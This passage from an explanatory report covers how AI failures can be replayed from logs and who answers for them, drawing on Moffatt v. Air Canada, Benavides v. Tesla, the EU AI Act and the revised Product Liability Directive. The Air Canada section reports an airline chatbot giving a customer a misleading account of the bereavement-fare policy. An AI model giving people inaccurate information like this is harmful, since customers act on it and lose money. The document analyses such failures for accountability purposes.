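| Exact model version, including the number format of its weights | The investigator tests a newer model that no longer makes the error |
| Complete input, including hidden instructions and any documents the system retrieved | A small difference in the prompt changes the answer |
| Settings such as temperature and confidence thresholds | The same scores lead to a different answer |
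| Random seed | The software draws different words |
| Software version, type of chip, and the state of the batch and cache (unless a deterministic mode was on) | A rounding difference reverses a near-tie |
| For an agent, everything its tools returned | The prices or flights it saw have changed |
| Original output | Nobody can tell whether the replay matches |

Kroll and colleagues call recording a program's whole environment an "unwieldy" solution, and it may be impractical for an agent that browses the web. It is much easier for an image classifier, because the weights, the processed image, the thresholds and the software version are nearly always enough to reproduce the label.

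Suppose a classifier misses a tumour. The investigator replays the stored scan, gets the same wrong answer, and then changes one thing at a time. The previous version of the classifier also misses the tumour, so the latest update didn't cause the failure. But the classifier does find the tumour in the scanner's original image, from before the hospital's archive compressed it, so the compression caused the failure.

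An exact replay of the failure doesn't settle who should answer for it. The developer may have failed to test compressed images, or the hospital may have ignored a warning not to use them. To decide, the investigator needs the instructions, the contract, the developer's test reports and any earlier complaints. A replay also doesn't show how likely the failure was, so if the system's answers vary, the investigator has to run it many times with different seeds.

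### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian customer won without any replay of the airline chatbot's answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

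Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within days, and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund and offered a coupon for 200 Canadian dollars.

Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found that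 the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer, Moffatt, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The screenshot and the airline's policy were enough to prove the error. Air Canada had to pay, but nobody explained why the chatbot gave that answer or how many other customers had received it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and most errors are harder to prove than one that contradicts a published policy.

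### Tesla's missing data

Technical records mattered much more in *Benavides v. Tesla*. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes the crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. While he was bending down to pick up a phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

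Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that the company's publicity had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Cooper and colleagues had already cited Tesla's response to Autopilot crashes as an example of scapegoating the user.

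To assess these arguments, the court needed to know what the car had detected. Minutes after the crash, the car had sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla maintained that it didn't have the file. Then a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found evidence of the upload, and Tesla located its copy. Its lawyers admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle but hadn't braked or warned McGee.

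In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's $43 million, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law.

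The dispute also exposes a weakness in relying on logs. The company that stands to lose a case often holds the only convenient copy.

Neither case shows how courts will treat general-purpose chatbots that cause physical or psychological harm. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in October that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, a claim that is still untested.

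### Logs and consistent performance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers before anything goes wrong, mainly for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Under *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. But the article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what other systems should record, so a developer could arguably comply without storing everything in the table above.

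*Article 15*, also on the Commission's site, requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The consistency requirement is weaker than requiring the same result for the same input. Classifier B from the first section, which fails at random, would meet it as long as its error rate stayed at 5%. So would an updated model that kept the same accuracy but changed many individual answers.

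*Article 72*, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to collect and analyse data on how each of their systems performs throughout its lifetime. The data could reveal a new kind of input, or a subset of cases where the system fails, that earlier tests had missed, if the organisations using the system report it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

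None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on updates to medical AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance is not binding, but if an update caused harm, an investigator could compare the plan with what the manufacturer did before releasing it.

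### Liability without fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes effect much sooner. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while they control the software. On 4 December, Austria's government had still not put the necessary bill before parliament.

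Under this kind of rule, known as strict liability, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. An occasional wrong label doesn't necessarily make a product defective, so the developer's evidence about failure rates still matters.

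Proving a defect in a neural network could be very hard for an individual, and the directive helps in two ways. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
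- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

If these rules had applied in the Tesla case, failing to hand over the crash file after a court order could itself have created a presumption that the car was defective. The directive's preamble also mentions products that lack logging functions the law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, a developer who ignores it may therefore find it harder to defend against a claim.

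Under strict liability, accountability depends less on consistency, because a claimant may win without replaying the failure or explaining how the network works. A repeatable failure is still good evidence of a defect, and a developer with complete records has a better chance of showing that something else caused the harm. But those records may be gone before a claim is filed, because the AI Act requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, while an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

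The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but ActuIA points out that it doesn't cover purely financial loss. So it wouldn't have helped Moffatt, and it wouldn't help an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejected. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over introducing such rules.

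American law often requires more evidence about the developer's choices. Turner and Richardson (1999) explain that under an influential summary of US product law, liability is strict for manufacturing defects but based on negligence for design defects. Every copy of a trained network has the same weights, so its errors look more like design defects. A claimant may then have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The developer's records of other versions it trained and tested could be more useful for this than a replay of the released version.

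### What developers can and can't control

Developers argue that they often don't control the conditions that cause a failure. The X-ray classifier in the earlier example failed far more often at one hospital than at the other, only because the hospitals took different images. A company that builds on someone else's language model can change the model's instructions, documents and tools. Users may also take less care if they know the developer will pay for any accident.

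No test can cover every situation, either. A letter in The Irish Times, *Revised EU directive could protect against some AI risks* (2026), accepts that nobody can guarantee that AI systems are correct or test them fully in advance, and gives this as a reason to welcome the new liability rules. Cooper and colleagues argue that whoever is best placed to prevent the failures that testing misses should bear the cost of them, since otherwise the victims bear it as bad luck. Strict liability also gives that party a reason to search for failures even when nobody could prove it was careless to miss them.

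Developers control which uses they permit and what they promise. The X-ray classifier's developer could publish separate error rates for bedside images, or make the software reject those images. The plaintiffs made a similar argument against Tesla, that it could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

Courts can also divide responsibility. The Miami jury assigned 67% of the blame to McGee, which reduced Tesla's share of the compensation. Under the EU directive, by contrast, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also count as a manufacturer. The directive lets courts reduce the compensation if the injured person's own carelessness contributed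 to the damage.

Manufacturers still have a defence for unknown errors. In most cases they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The test is whether existing methods could have revealed the defect, even if the manufacturer never tried them. A developer who never looked for data slices where its model fails could not rely on this defence if the available tools would have found them.
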